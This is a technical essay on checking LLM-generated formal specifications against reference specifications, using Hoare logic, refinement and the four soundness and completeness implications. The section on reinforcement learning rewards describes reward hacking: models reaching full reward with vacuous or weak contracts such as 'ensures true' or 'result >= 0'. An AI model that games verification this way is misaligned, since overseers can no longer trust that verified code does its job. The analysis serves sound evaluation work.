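# Soundness and completeness checks between generated and reference specifications

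## Contracts, reference specifications and what verification leaves unchecked

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what a specification requires. Testing runs the program on chosen inputs, whereas a proof covers every input the specification allows. People traditionally wrote the specification by hand, but large language models can now write the code, the specification and the proof together. This creates a new problem, because the proof can be valid even if the specification requires almost nothing of the program.

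One safeguard is to compare the generated specification with a reference specification that people have written or checked. The soundness check tests whether the generated specification implies the reference, and the completeness check tests whether the reference implies the generated specification. If both hold, the specifications are logically equivalent, even if their wording differs.

### The two conditions of a contract

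A function's specification is usually a contract with two conditions. The precondition is what inputs must satisfy for the function's guarantee to apply. The postcondition defines which outputs are acceptable for each input that satisfies the precondition.

Array search makes a convenient small example. The function receives an array a and a value t that occurs somewhere in it, and returns a position i where t sits. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the contract looks like this:

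```
method Find(a: array<int>, t: int) returns (i: int)
  requires exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == t
  ensures  0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == t
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, "t occurs in a". The `ensures` line is the postcondition, "i is a valid index and a[i] = t". Let this specification be the trusted reference, with precondition Pr and postcondition Qr. Let Pg and Qg be the precondition and postcondition that a model writes for the same task.

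If a = [7, 3, 7] and t = 7, positions 0 and 2 both hold a 7, and the reference allows either answer. A program that scans from the left returns 0, and one that scans from the right returns 2. Both are correct because the task was to find any occurrence of t. Meyer (2015), in *Theory of Programs*, defines a postcondition as a relation, which may pair one input with several acceptable results. A good contract can therefore be looser than any single program that meets it.

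### Hoare triples and termination

The standard notation for "this program meets this contract" is the Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}. It means that if P holds before the program C runs, then Q holds when C finishes. Hoare introduced the idea in 1969 in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, which set out rules for proving such statements from the text of a program.

"When C finishes" doesn't cover runs in which C never finishes. Partial correctness therefore applies only to runs that end, while total correctness also requires every run from an admitted input to end.

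Hoare's worked example, a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction, shows the difference between partial and total correctness. Both inputs are non-negative integers. The remainder r starts at x and the quotient q at 0; as long as y ≤ r, the program subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Hoare proves, with no precondition, that x = r + y × q and r < y on completion. If y = 0, however, the subtraction leaves r unchanged and the loop runs forever. The triple still holds because it applies only to runs that terminate. Under total correctness it would be false, and the contract would need a precondition such as y > 0. Hoare attached the proviso "provided that the program successfully terminates" to the notation.

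Current tools and papers differ on whether a "verified" program must terminate. Dafny normally requires a termination proof, though a programmer can write `decreases *` on a loop or method to skip it. Verus, a verifier for Rust, requires a termination argument by default for loops and recursive executable functions. Verus' *Lightweight termination checking* describes this check as closer to a lint than a guarantee, because it assumes that every called function also terminates. Among recent studies of generated contracts, *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the triple over terminating runs only, while *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes termination in it.

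### What a verifier establishes

Dafny and Verus translate the program and its contract into logical formulas and pass them to an SMT solver, an automatic prover that handles arithmetic, arrays and similar theories. The programmer usually has to write an invariant for each loop, a statement that stays true on every pass. If the solver proves all the formulas, the verifier accepts the program.

Lean is a proof assistant, so the user states a theorem about the program and Lean checks a proof of it. One way to prove such a theorem, taught in Lean's *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen*, uses the weakest precondition, which is the most permissive condition on inputs under which the program guarantees the postcondition. For a left-to-right scan and the postcondition of array search, the weakest precondition is "t occurs in a".

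In every case, acceptance means that the code meets the contract supplied with it. The proof doesn't show that the contract is the right one. For Hoare, the most important property of a program is that it does what its user intended, and his method applies only where someone can state those intentions rigorously. Lean's language reference similarly says that checking a proof is meaningful only if the formal statement corresponds to its intended informal meaning. A person who writes a contract by hand has at least had to think about that correspondence, but when a model writes both the code and the contract, nobody may have thought about it.

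A bad contract also causes problems outside its own function, because verifiers check a program one function at a time. Dafny checks that the precondition holds at each call and assumes it when verifying the function's body. When verifying the caller, it relies only on the postcondition to determine what the call does. If the contract of `Find` left out the bounds on `i`, a caller that reads `a[i]` could not be proved to stay inside the array, even if the code inside `Find` were correct.

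### Contracts that every program meets

Suppose a model writes `requires false` above `Find`. No input satisfies this precondition, so there is nothing to prove. If the model instead writes the postcondition `ensures true`, every output satisfies it. In both cases any body passes verification, including one that always returns −5.

Such a specification is vacuous, meaning that every program satisfies it, because it admits no input or allows every output. However, under total correctness `ensures true` still requires the program to terminate, and Dafny still reports an error if, for example, an array read might go out of bounds. `requires false` removes even those obligations, because the verifier may assume the precondition on entry, and everything follows from a false assumption.

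Vacuity can be harder to see. If a method has no `ensures` clause, Dafny supplies `ensures true`. The Dafny manual also gives an example of a method that takes a parameter whose type has no values. Its postcondition requires it to return 7, but its body returns 10. The method still verifies because no caller could ever supply the argument.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reran an earlier pipeline that writes Dafny programs, using Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, with ten attempts at each. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the attempts, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` clause, so the acceptance rate is not a rate of correct programs. On two other benchmarks, the share without an `ensures` clause was about 90%. The prompt explains much of this result: its example was a method without a postcondition, accompanied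 by test expectations that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs.

Wang and colleagues got a very different figure for workflows that do ask for a contract. Of 7,081 accepted Verus programs from several models and workflows, only 104 (about 1.5%) had a provably false precondition or a provably trivial postcondition. But only 42.3% of the accepted programs passed all three of their checks, which looked for this kind of vacuity, tested the contract on concrete inputs and outputs, and compared it with a reference.

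Most problematic contracts require something of the output, but too little. Vempaty and colleagues illustrate this with a method that should return the maximum of a list. Its postcondition uses a predicate named `MaxCorrect`, which only requires the result to be non-negative. The method returns 0 for [5, 3, 7], and Dafny accepts it. A test for `ensures true` would not catch this contract, because the contract does rule out negative results.

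### Why a reward for acceptance favours empty contracts

Reinforcement learning samples several outputs from a model, scores them, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the score is verifier acceptance, an exact contract and an empty one, such as `ensures true`, get the same score when they pass. But the empty contract passes more often because it requires almost nothing of the code or its invariants. An exact contract needs correct code and usually the right loop invariants, and one missing invariant is enough to make the proof fail.

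The reward that Huang and colleagues use to train models to write Dafny contracts for existing code can favour empty contracts over serious ones. An output scores 0.05 if it contains extractable code, another 0.15 if that code compiles and another 0.30 if it verifies. The remaining 0.50 depends on how many wrong outputs the contract rejects. An empty contract that verifies would score 0.50, while a serious contract whose proof fails scores 0.20. In a batch of seven serious failures and one empty contract, the average would be about 0.24, so training would push the model towards the empty contract and away from the serious ones. Such a batch is plausible, since even the trained 7-billion-parameter model produced verifiable output in only about one sample in ten on their main benchmark.

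Huang and colleagues recognized the problem and give zero reward to contracts such as `ensures true` and `requires false`. This rules out the crudest cases, but training can still favour contracts that are merely easy to satisfy, even if the model has no intention to cheat. The training logs in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) include programs that earned full reward by meeting a postcondition as weak as `result >= 0` without implementing the intended algorithm.

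### Stronger, weaker and unimplementable

Comparing contracts requires ordering them by strength, because sorting them into empty and non-empty is too coarse. Condition A is stronger than condition B, and B weaker than A, if A implies B but B does not imply A. For array search, "a[i] = t at a valid index i, and no earlier position holds t" is stronger than the reference postcondition. On [7, 3, 7] with t = 7, it allows only the answer 0. "i is a valid index" is weaker than the reference postcondition and allows 0, 1 and 2.

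Strengthening a precondition weakens the whole contract, because it demands more of the caller and leaves the program fewer inputs to handle. One contract is stronger than another if it admits at least the same inputs and allows no extra outputs for the inputs they share. Meyer calls this relation refinement. A model can therefore weaken a contract even if it keeps the reference postcondition. If its precondition requires that t occur exactly once, a program may return anything for [7, 3, 7], because the contract no longer covers that input.

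A stronger specification is not always better, because it may be impossible to implement. If the model removes the precondition from array search, the result is formally stronger than the reference, since it covers every array and every t. But for a = [7, 3, 7] and t = 5, it requires a position that holds a 5, and the array has none. A specification is unimplementable if it admits some input for which no output satisfies the postcondition. Meyer calls an implementable specification "feasible", and points out that an infeasible one that admits every input and allows no output refines every specification over the same states, which puts it at the top of the ordering.

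The verifier will often catch this, since no code that returns an answer can meet the contract. Under partial correctness, however, a program that loops forever meets it. For example, when y = 0 in Hoare's division program, no remainder is smaller than the divisor, and the triple holds only because the program never returns.

Missing code can also let a false claim pass verification. Dafny's *proof dependencies* (2023), a post on the language's blog, includes a search method that has no body but is specified to return a position strictly between two bounds. When a caller passes the bounds 0 and 1, no such integer exists, but the verifier still assumes that the specification holds. Any assertion can be proved from that contradiction, including the post's assertion that a search for 43 in [42, 43] returned the position of 42.

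### Contracts as sets of programs

Two contracts can be worded differently and still be equivalent, so a useful comparison considers which programs satisfy each one. Both the left-to-right scan and the right-to-left scan satisfy the reference contract for array search. A program that satisfies this contract can do anything when t is absent, because the contract doesn't cover those inputs. If a second contract has the same precondition but requires the first occurrence, the left-to-right scan satisfies it and the right-to-left scan doesn't. Every program that satisfies this second contract also satisfies the reference. All of these programs satisfy `ensures true`, but so do many useless ones.

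Sometimes a generated contract and its reference each accept programs that the other rejects. Suppose the contract requires a sorted array that contains t and demands the first occurrence. It accepts a program that works on sorted arrays but returns wrong results on others, and it rejects a right-to-left scan. The reference rejects the first program but accepts the scan. Comparing any generated contract with its reference therefore means determining which programs each accepts and whether one set contains the other.

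## The two directions written as four implications

Nobody can list every program that meets a contract, so a comparison has to work on the conditions. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 Lean programming tasks with reference specifications, compares them using four implications. Below, x is a function's inputs and y is its output, ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". Each implication has to hold for every x and y.

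| | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness direction | Pr(x) ⇒ Pg(x) | Pr(x) ∧ Qg(x, y) ⇒ Qr(x, y) |
| Completeness direction | Pg(x) ⇒ Pr(x) | Pr(x) ∧ Qr(x, y) ⇒ Qg(x, y) |

The soundness direction should guarantee that every program meeting the generated contract also meets the reference. If a program meets the generated contract and an input x satisfies Pr, then x also satisfies Pg, because Pr implies Pg. The program's output y therefore satisfies Qg. Pr(x) and Qg(x, y) together imply Qr(x, y), so the program gives an acceptable answer on every input the reference admits. The proof assumes nothing about the program except that it meets the generated contract, so the two implications are enough to establish soundness for all such programs.

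Suppose a model writes an array search contract with no precondition. Its postcondition requires the program to return the first position of t if t occurs in the array, and −1 if it doesn't. Pr implies Pg because Pg is "true". The generated postcondition also implies the reference postcondition, because the first position of t is a position where t occurs. Any program verified against this contract therefore also satisfies the reference contract.

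### Why the precondition arrow runs the other way

For soundness, the reference precondition must imply the generated one, and the generated postcondition must imply the reference one. These opposite directions are easy to get wrong because "the generated contract should be at least as strong" sounds as if both of its conditions should be stronger.

A stronger precondition weakens the contract because it lets the program assume more, while a stronger postcondition requires more of the program.

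Ye and colleagues argue this using sets of accepted programs. If the postcondition stays fixed and the precondition admits more inputs, a program must also satisfy the postcondition on the extra inputs, so the new set of accepted programs lies inside the old one. If the precondition instead admits fewer inputs, the new set contains the old one.

The example is a function that removes the element at index k from an array s. The reference precondition is k < s.size, where s.size is the number of elements. For the array [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], it allows indices 0 to 4.

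Suppose the model writes k < s.size − 1 and copies the reference postcondition. The new precondition admits only 0 to 3. A program that works correctly except at the last index, where it returns the array unchanged, meets the generated contract, which doesn't cover k = 4, but fails the reference. At k = 4, Pr is true and Pg is false, so Pr ⇒ Pg fails. The generated precondition is stricter, but the added restriction applies only to the caller, who must now avoid the last index.

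If the model instead writes k < s.size + 1, every index below 5 is also below 6, so Pr ⇒ Pg holds. The completeness direction now fails, because k = 5 satisfies Pg but not Pr. At k = 5 the postcondition requires a four-element result that agrees with s at positions 0 to 4. A four-element array has no position 4 (Lean evaluates it to the default value 0, and s has a 5 there), so no output works and the contract is unimplementable. The set of terminating programs that meet it is empty, and the empty set is a subset of every set, so the contract still passes both soundness checks.

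### The completeness direction and its small asymmetry

The completeness direction uses the same argument with the two specifications swapped. If a program meets the reference and an input x satisfies Pg, then x also satisfies Pr, because Pg implies Pr. The program's output y therefore satisfies Qr. Since Pr(x) and Qr(x, y) together imply Qg(x, y), the program also meets the generated contract.

The proof started from an input that satisfies Pg, but the last step didn't use that fact. An exact mirror image of the soundness direction would check Pg ∧ Qr ⇒ Qg, which is a weaker condition when Pg is stronger than Pr and is still enough for the proof. Ye and colleagues use Pr in both postcondition checks. Their version never accepts a bad contract, but it can reject a contract that every program meeting the reference would satisfy.

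If both directions hold, the two preconditions admit the same inputs, and on those inputs the two postconditions allow the same outputs. This is also Meyer's definition of equivalence. The postconditions may still differ on inputs that neither precondition admits, since no program has to satisfy them there.

### The refinement order behind the checks

These implications are much older than language models. Under the rule of consequence, from Hoare's 1969 paper, a proved triple remains true if its precondition becomes stronger or its postcondition becomes weaker. In the notation used here, if {Pg} C {Qg} has been proved, Pr ⇒ Pg, and Qg ⇒ Qr, then {Pr} C {Qr} follows without re-examining C. Hoare's rule transfers a proof about one program to a second contract, and the soundness direction makes the same inference in advance for every program.

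Hoare's rule requires Qg ⇒ Qr without the extra assumption Pr. Adding the assumption is safe because a postcondition relates the output to the original input. If x satisfied Pr when the program started, Pr still holds for that original x when the program ends.

Liskov and Wing applied the pattern to object-oriented programs in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (1994). When an object of a subtype stands in for an object of its supertype, callers rely only on the supertype's contract. The replacement method must therefore require no more of its callers than the original and guarantee at least as much.

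Meyer's refinement relation restores the assumption, because it compares results only on inputs that the original specification admits. It is exactly Pr ⇒ Pg together with Pr ∧ Qg ⇒ Qr. (His definition also requires the refining specification to cover all states of the original, a condition that two contracts for the same function signature meet automatically.) He proves that if A refines B and B refines C, then A refines C. If two specifications refine each other, they are equivalent in the sense given above.

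Dafny has refinement built into the language. *Programming Language Features for Refinement* (Koenig and Leino, 2016) describes how one module can refine another, on the principle that any caller that is correct with the original stays correct with the refinement. In one example, the original module contains a method `Max` whose result must be at least as large as both inputs, so its contract would allow the answer 100 for the inputs 10 and 20. The refining module adds an `ensures` clause requiring the result to equal one of the inputs, and a caller can now prove that the answer is 20. Weakening the precondition would be just as sound, according to Koenig and Leino, but Dafny has no syntax for it.

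### Which inputs the postcondition check should cover

The assumption on the left of a postcondition check is a guard that limits the comparison to certain inputs. Some papers use Pr as the guard, some use Pg, and some use none, and the choice changes which contracts pass.

Like Ye and colleagues, *Re:Form* (2025) uses Pr as a guard. It trains models to add contracts to Dafny code and checks only the soundness direction. It writes the postcondition part as Pr ⇒ (Qg ⇒ Qr), which is equivalent to Pr ∧ Qg ⇒ Qr.

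In the soundness direction this guard is exact, as long as some program meets the generated contract. Suppose that Pr ⇒ Pg holds but the postcondition check fails for some x and y. Then Pr(x) and Qg(x, y) hold, but Qr(x, y) doesn't. Take a program that meets the generated contract and change it to return y on x. It still meets the generated contract but violates the reference. So whenever the postcondition check fails, some wrong program would pass verification against the generated contract.

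In the completeness direction, the same guard, Pr, is too strict. Suppose a model's precondition for array search requires t to occur exactly once, and its postcondition requires the output to be the index of the first occurrence. If t occurs only once, any occurrence is the first, so every program that meets the reference specification also meets the generated one. But the check Pr ∧ Qr ⇒ Qg fails for [7, 3, 7] and t = 7, because the output 2 satisfies Qr but isn't the index of the first occurrence. The generated precondition, Pg, excludes that array, so the check would pass with Pg as the guard.

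There is a case for the stricter version. Ye and colleagues score each condition separately, and "the first occurrence" would be too demanding if it replaced Qr in the reference contract. The check correctly detects this, but it doesn't test whether one set of programs contains the other.

With the Pr guard, one mistake can also fail two checks. Suppose the generated precondition requires t to be the first element of the array and the generated postcondition requires i = 0. This answer is right on every input the generated precondition allows, so the only fault is that the precondition is too narrow. But for [3, 7] and t = 7, which the reference allows, i = 0 satisfies Qg and not Qr. Both soundness checks therefore fail, and a developer may look for a second bug in the postcondition.

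Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) avoid that double report in *Spec-Harness*, which tests contracts for Java methods on concrete inputs and outputs instead of against a reference contract. They apply each postcondition only where the generated precondition, Pg, holds. Otherwise, they argue, a correct postcondition would be penalized on inputs that its own precondition excludes.

Because Pg ∧ Qg ⇒ Qr assumes the generated precondition, a narrow precondition can hide a bad postcondition. If the model writes `requires false`, then Pg ∧ Qg is never true, and the implication holds whatever Qg contains. Only the separate check Pr ⇒ Pg reveals the fault. Misu and colleagues accept this for correct outputs. A valid input that the precondition excludes passes their test trivially, and a separate score for the precondition records the exclusion. They are stricter about wrong outputs, and count one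 as rejected only if the precondition admits the input and the postcondition rules out the output.

A guard that uses Pg can also wrongly reject a contract whose precondition is wider than the reference precondition. The search contract that returns −1 for a missing t is stronger than the reference, so it should pass the soundness direction. But for [7, 3, 7] and t = 5, Pg is true and the output −1 satisfies Qg but not Qr, which requires a valid index. The check therefore fails on an input that the reference precondition excludes.

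Wang and colleagues compare the postconditions on all inputs, without a guard. Their four checks, L1 to L4, are Pr ⇒ Pg, Qg ⇒ Qr, Pg ⇒ Pr and Qr ⇒ Qg. *SkillForge* (2026), a system that generates verified Dafny programs, also tests two unguarded equivalences, one between the preconditions and one between the postconditions.

Without a guard, the search contract with the −1 answer fails for the same reason as before. Even two equivalent contracts can fail. A model might keep the reference precondition, "t occurs in a", and repeat it in the postcondition as "if t occurs in a, then a[i] = t at a valid index i". The same programs satisfy the contract with or without the repetition. But if t is absent, this postcondition allows every output and Qr allows none, so Qg ⇒ Qr is false. Wang and colleagues found a case of this kind in their data, in a function that returns the smallest element of an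 array. After they repaired the reference, one generated contract still failed L2, only because the comparison didn't assume that the array was non-empty.

They know that the unguarded checks are stronger than necessary, but keep them because each involves only one kind of clause, so a failure of L2 points to the postconditions. A guard would mix the two kinds in one formula and make the failure harder to interpret. The choice is reasonable for diagnosis, but while the contracts are equivalent if all four checks pass, a failure of L2 or L4 still leaves someone to find out whether the disagreement concerns any input that matters.

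Wang and colleagues mention a guarded alternative that assumes both preconditions: Pr ∧ Pg ⇒ (Qg ⇒ Qr). They don't discuss one of its advantages, which is that the same guard is right in both directions once that direction's precondition check has passed. If Pr ⇒ Pg holds, Pr ∧ Pg is equivalent to Pr, the exact guard for soundness. If Pg ⇒ Pr holds, it is equivalent to Pg, the exact guard for completeness. Without the precondition check, the guarded implication proves little, because it always holds for two contracts whose preconditions have no input in common.

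A test of full equivalence requires the preconditions to admit the same inputs, so guarding with Pr, Pg or both gives the same result. Only the unguarded version can reject an equivalent contract.

### The whole contract as one formula

A contract can also be written as a single condition on input-output pairs: P(x) → Q(x, y), or "if the input satisfies P, then the output satisfies Q". The arrow → means the same as ⇒, but is used within a contract rather than between two contracts. Huang and colleagues build this formula to test Dafny contracts. Their tool joins all the `requires` clauses with "and", does the same with the `ensures` clauses, and puts → between the two groups. A contract accepts a pair if the formula is true for it.

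The formula accepts every pair whose input fails the precondition, whatever the output. A precondition that is too strong therefore adds accepted pairs, just as a postcondition that is too weak does. Huang and colleagues give the example of a method that returns the maximum of an array. Its contract requires at least two elements and promises only a non-negative result. The contract accepts the output 5 for [3, 1, 2], because 5 is non-negative. It also accepts the output 3 for [5], because the precondition excludes arrays with one element.

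This gives another way to remember the direction of the precondition arrow. P is on the left of the implication P → Q, so a stronger P, which is harder to satisfy, makes the implication weaker. A stronger Q makes the implication stronger.

In this form the soundness direction is one implication:

(Pg → Qg) ⇒ (Pr → Qr)

Pg → Qg is true if Pg is false or Qg is true. The single implication therefore splits into two requirements, with ¬ for "not":

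- Pr ∧ ¬Pg ⇒ Qr
- Pr ∧ Qg ⇒ Qr

The lower line is the postcondition check with Pr as its guard. The upper line replaces Pr ⇒ Pg with a weaker condition. The generated precondition may exclude an input that the reference accepts, but only if Qr allows every possible output for that input.

### Moving a precondition into the postcondition

The two tests can disagree about a very ordinary rewriting. Suppose the model drops the precondition of array search and makes it an "if" inside the postcondition:

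```
method Find(a: array<int>, t: int) returns (i: int)
  ensures (exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == t)
          ==> 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == t
```

Pg is now "true" and Qg is Pr → Qr. The single formula for this contract is true → (Pr → Qr), which simplifies to Pr → Qr. This is also the formula for the reference, so a test that compares single formulas finds no difference.

The rewritten contract passes the soundness direction of the clause-by-clause test but fails the completeness direction. Both soundness checks pass because Pr ⇒ true holds, and Pr and Pr → Qr together imply Qr. In the completeness direction, Qr implies Pr → Qr, but true ⇒ Pr fails for any array that doesn't contain t.

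With the unguarded checks of Wang and colleagues, it fails in both directions. If t is absent, Pr → Qr is true and Qr is false, so L2 fails along with L3. Yet they define soundness and completeness by accepted pairs, and by that definition the two contracts are equivalent. They attribute the mismatch between the definition and their four checks to the missing guards on L2 and L4. Adding the guards would make L2 hold here, but L3 would still fail.

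Which test is right depends on whether correctness requires termination. A search that starts at position 0 and wraps around at the end of the array finds t if t occurs, but runs forever on [7, 3, 7] with t = 5. Under total correctness, it meets the reference, which covers only arrays that contain t. It fails the rewritten contract, which covers all arrays and so requires the program to stop on all of them. The rewritten contract is strictly stronger, and the clause-by-clause test correctly reports a difference. Under partial correctness, a run that never ends breaks no contract, so the program meets both.

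Under partial correctness, the single formula is an exact test for every pair of contracts. Suppose the generated contract accepts some pair (x, y) that the reference rejects. A program that returns y on x and loops forever on all other inputs meets the generated contract and fails the reference. If there is no such pair, every program that meets the generated contract also meets the reference. Under total correctness, the single formula loses information because it records which outputs a contract allows but not which inputs require the program to produce one.

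In real verifiers, a precondition also affects which code verifies and what callers must prove. A simple scan that moves right until it finds t, without checking for the end of the array, is safe if t occurs. Dafny can verify it with the original precondition and a suitable loop invariant. Without the precondition, Dafny has to reject it, because the scan could read past the end. The original contract requires each caller to prove that t occurs before calling `Find`. The rewritten one drops that requirement, but a caller can conclude something about the result only if it can prove that t occurs. In Ye and colleagues' Lean tasks, the function takes a proof of the precondition as an argument, so a different precondition gives the function a different type.

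The four implications also do not cover differences in termination. In Koenig and Leino's `Max` example, the first module uses `decreases *` to let the method run forever, and the refining module replaces it with a measure that proves termination. If two contracts have identical `requires` and `ensures` clauses but only one has `decreases *`, all four implications hold, yet a program that loops forever can meet the contract with `decreases *` and fail the other. Comparing preconditions and postconditions is therefore enough only if both contracts treat termination the same way.

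### What different papers call "sound" and "complete"

*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) examines a generated contract for a method that should return the elements two arrays share. The postcondition requires every returned value to be in both arrays, without repeats, but it doesn't require the method to return all the shared values. If the arrays share 4 and 5, it accepts the correct output [4, 5] but also the incorrect output [4]. In Lahiri's terms the contract is "correct (or sound)" because it accepts the expected output, and incomplete because it also accepts a wrong one. Ye and colleagues use the two words the opposite way, so in their terms the contract is complete and unsound.

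The swap usually occurs because the papers compare the contract with different things. Ye and colleagues compare it with a reference contract and treat it as a filter for programs. A sound filter accepts only correct programs, and a complete one accepts every correct program. Huang and colleagues compare the contract with the code and treat it as a description, which is sound if it is true of everything the code does and complete if it excludes everything the code doesn't do. This usage suits a verifier, because proving that the code meets its contract establishes soundness but not completeness.

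The change of comparison also changes which contracts look defective. Huang and colleagues measure how tightly a contract fits deterministic code. In their sense, the reference contract for array search is incomplete relative to a left-to-right scan, because it allows the answer 2 for [7, 3, 7] and the scan never returns 2. By this measure, a contract that deliberately leaves a choice open looks defective, and one that faithfully describes a bug looks perfect.

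Others use the words in much the same way when they compare a contract with test cases. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSpecBench*, call a specification correct if it accepts valid behaviour and complete if it rejects invalid behaviour. In *ATLAS* (2025), a toolkit for producing verified programs in bulk, soundness lemmas check that the contract fits the test cases, and completeness lemmas check that it rules out other outputs. One version of the completeness lemma is proved by deriving a contradiction from any alternative output, so it holds only if the contract permits a single answer. The array-search reference would fail this check. Lahiri considers a similar check but decides against it because [4, 5] and [5, 4] are both good answers to the shared-elements task.

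*Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) treats a contract as a way to find bugs. A contract is sound if every violation reveals a real bug, and complete if every buggy program produces a violation. The paper gives the example of a function that returns the largest prime factor of n and assumes that n is greater than 1 and not prime. An earlier method generated a postcondition but no precondition, so a verifier reported a bug in the correct code for n = 1. This false alarm makes the contract unsound in the paper's terms. When the contract is compared with a reference contract, however, the same fault is a failure of Pg ⇒ Pr, which belongs to the completeness direction.

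The object of comparison doesn't explain every case. Wang and colleagues first define soundness and completeness relative to code, and even there a contract is sound if it accepts only correct pairs. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of competitive-programming problems for Verus, defines both words over programs, much as Ye and colleagues do, but swaps the names. In its definitions, a specification is sound if every correct program satisfies it, and complete if every program that satisfies it is correct.

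Xie and colleagues' choice seems to come from how they check soundness. They take code that an online judge has accepted, prove in Verus that it meets the contract, and conclude that the contract is sound, again using the word in the verifier's sense. However, the proof covers less than their definition. Suppose the task allows any occurrence of t but the contract demands the first. A left-to-right scan provably meets that contract, yet the contract rejects a correct right-to-left scan. Xie and colleagues also have people review every contract, and those reviewers have to catch such cases.

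*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) treats a contract as the set of valid pairs, those with a valid input and an acceptable output. This corresponds to P ∧ Q, whereas the single formula above uses P → Q. A sound contract accepts no invalid pairs, so a sound precondition admits no invalid inputs, which is Pg ⇒ Pr. The paper uses "sound" and "complete" as Ye and colleagues do for postconditions, but swaps the two terms for preconditions.

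A contract with `requires false` accepts no pair under P ∧ Q, so it counts as perfectly sound, but it accepts every pair under P → Q, which makes it as weak as a contract can be. Agarwal and colleagues still reject such a contract because they also require completeness. They warn that a program verified against an unsound specification may be incorrect, but for preconditions that warning applies to incompleteness instead. Their example of an incomplete precondition, for a binary search, requires a strictly increasing array and so excludes valid arrays with repeated values. A program that meets the contract could fail on those arrays.

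Misu and colleagues also name the checks by what a condition accepts and rejects. For both inputs and outputs, a correct condition accepts the good cases and a complete one rejects the bad cases. Their "complete" therefore means what Agarwal and colleagues call "sound" in both columns where a condition must reject cases.

The table gives each work's names for the four checks. The formulas leave out the guards. Where a work has no reference contract, Pr and Qr stand for whatever is used there to decide which inputs are valid and which outputs are right. A dash means the work doesn't define that check.

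| Work | Compares the contract with | Pr ⇒ Pg (admits all valid inputs) | Qg ⇒ Qr (rules out wrong outputs) | Pg ⇒ Pr (rules out invalid inputs) | Qr ⇒ Qg (allows all right outputs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | a reference contract | sound | sound | complete | complete |
| Wang and colleagues | a reference contract | sound | sound | complete | complete |
| Xie and colleagues | all correct programs | complete | complete | sound | sound |
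| Richter and Wehrheim | correct code and its valid inputs | complete | complete | sound | sound |
| Huang and colleagues | the code's behaviour | complete | complete | – | sound |
| Lahiri | test outputs | – | complete | – | correct or sound |
| Misu and colleagues | test runs | correct | complete | complete | correct |
| Agarwal and colleagues | the informal task, through tests | complete | sound | sound | complete |

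From here on, I use the names in the top two rows, even when a paper names its checks differently. The soundness direction requires both Pr ⇒ Pg and Pr ∧ Qg ⇒ Qr, and a contract that passes it is at least as strong as the reference. The completeness direction requires both Pg ⇒ Pr and Pr ∧ Qr ⇒ Qg, and a contract that passes it is at most as strong as the reference.

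## Generated implies reference: finding weak postconditions and over-strong preconditions

Suppose a model keeps the reference precondition for array search, "t occurs in a", but its postcondition only requires i to be a valid index. For [7, 3, 7] and t = 7, the output i = 1 satisfies Qg but fails Qr because a[1] is 3, which refutes Pr ∧ Qg ⇒ Qr. A program that always returns the middle position, `a.Length / 2`, would pass verification against this contract and return this wrong answer on [7, 3, 7].

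Now suppose the model copies the reference postcondition but also requires the array to be sorted, perhaps because binary search needs it. [7, 3, 7] satisfies Pr but not Pg, so Pr ⇒ Pg fails. With t = 7, binary search reads the 3 in the middle of this array, moves right and happens to find the second 7. On [7, 3, 5] it also moves right, so it misses the 7 at position 0. The check fails for both arrays, whatever a particular program does with them, because the generated contract guarantees nothing for unsorted arrays.

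Both faulty contracts pass the checks in the completeness direction, because "i is a valid index and a[i] = t" implies "i is a valid index", and "a is sorted and contains t" implies "a contains t". The vacuous contract, `requires false` with `ensures true`, also passes, since false implies any precondition and any postcondition implies true. It fails both checks in the soundness direction because its precondition excludes every valid input and its postcondition allows every wrong output.

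### Postconditions that leave out a requirement

Weak postconditions written by models often state something relevant about the answer but leave out one requirement. Agarwal and colleagues found several in their 581 tasks from Codeforces, a programming contest site. One task is to pair up all the integers from l to r so that the two numbers in each pair have no common divisor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from OpenAI, wrote a postcondition that only rules out pairs in which both numbers are even. For the range 3 to 6, it accepts the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6), although 3 divides both 3 and 6.

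Another task gives a list of sticks and asks for four that form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area. Codex wrote a helper function that compares two such ratios, but its postcondition never calls the function, so the contract accepts any rectangle the sticks can form. The contract from Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, only requires the four lengths to form two equal pairs. It accepts 12, 12, 1, 1 when the sticks are 1, 1, 10000 and 10000, and it also accepts four sides of length −1.

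The missing requirement can be much smaller. In a task from Ye and colleagues, a function adds two numbers stored as lists of digits in reverse order, so 5 + 7 should give [2, 1]. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a contract that requires the right sum and valid digits but does not forbid leading zeros. The contract therefore also accepts [2, 1, 0], and a program could add any number of leading zeros and still pass verification.

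A postcondition can also be weak because it covers only a few inputs. Daikon, an older tool that infers contracts from recorded program runs, produces many such postconditions. Misu and colleagues describe a typical one for the absolute-value function. It covers only three inputs and limits the result to three outputs, all taken from the recorded runs. For any other input, it allows any result.

### What happened when contracts had to reject wrong answers

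Agarwal and colleagues measured how much such faults affect a benchmark score. They had no reference contracts, so they tested whether each generated contract accepts and rejects the right inputs and outputs. Many of their tests come from "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break each other's programs. If a hack made a program print a wrong answer, that answer becomes a test that the postcondition must reject. Each task has at least five such wrong answers, and 55 on average.

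GPT-5.3-Codex passed all the tests that a contract should accept, which are valid inputs and right answers, on 77% of the tasks. Its pass rate fell to 58% when the tests that a contract should reject were also counted. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82% to 78%, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 59% to 51%.

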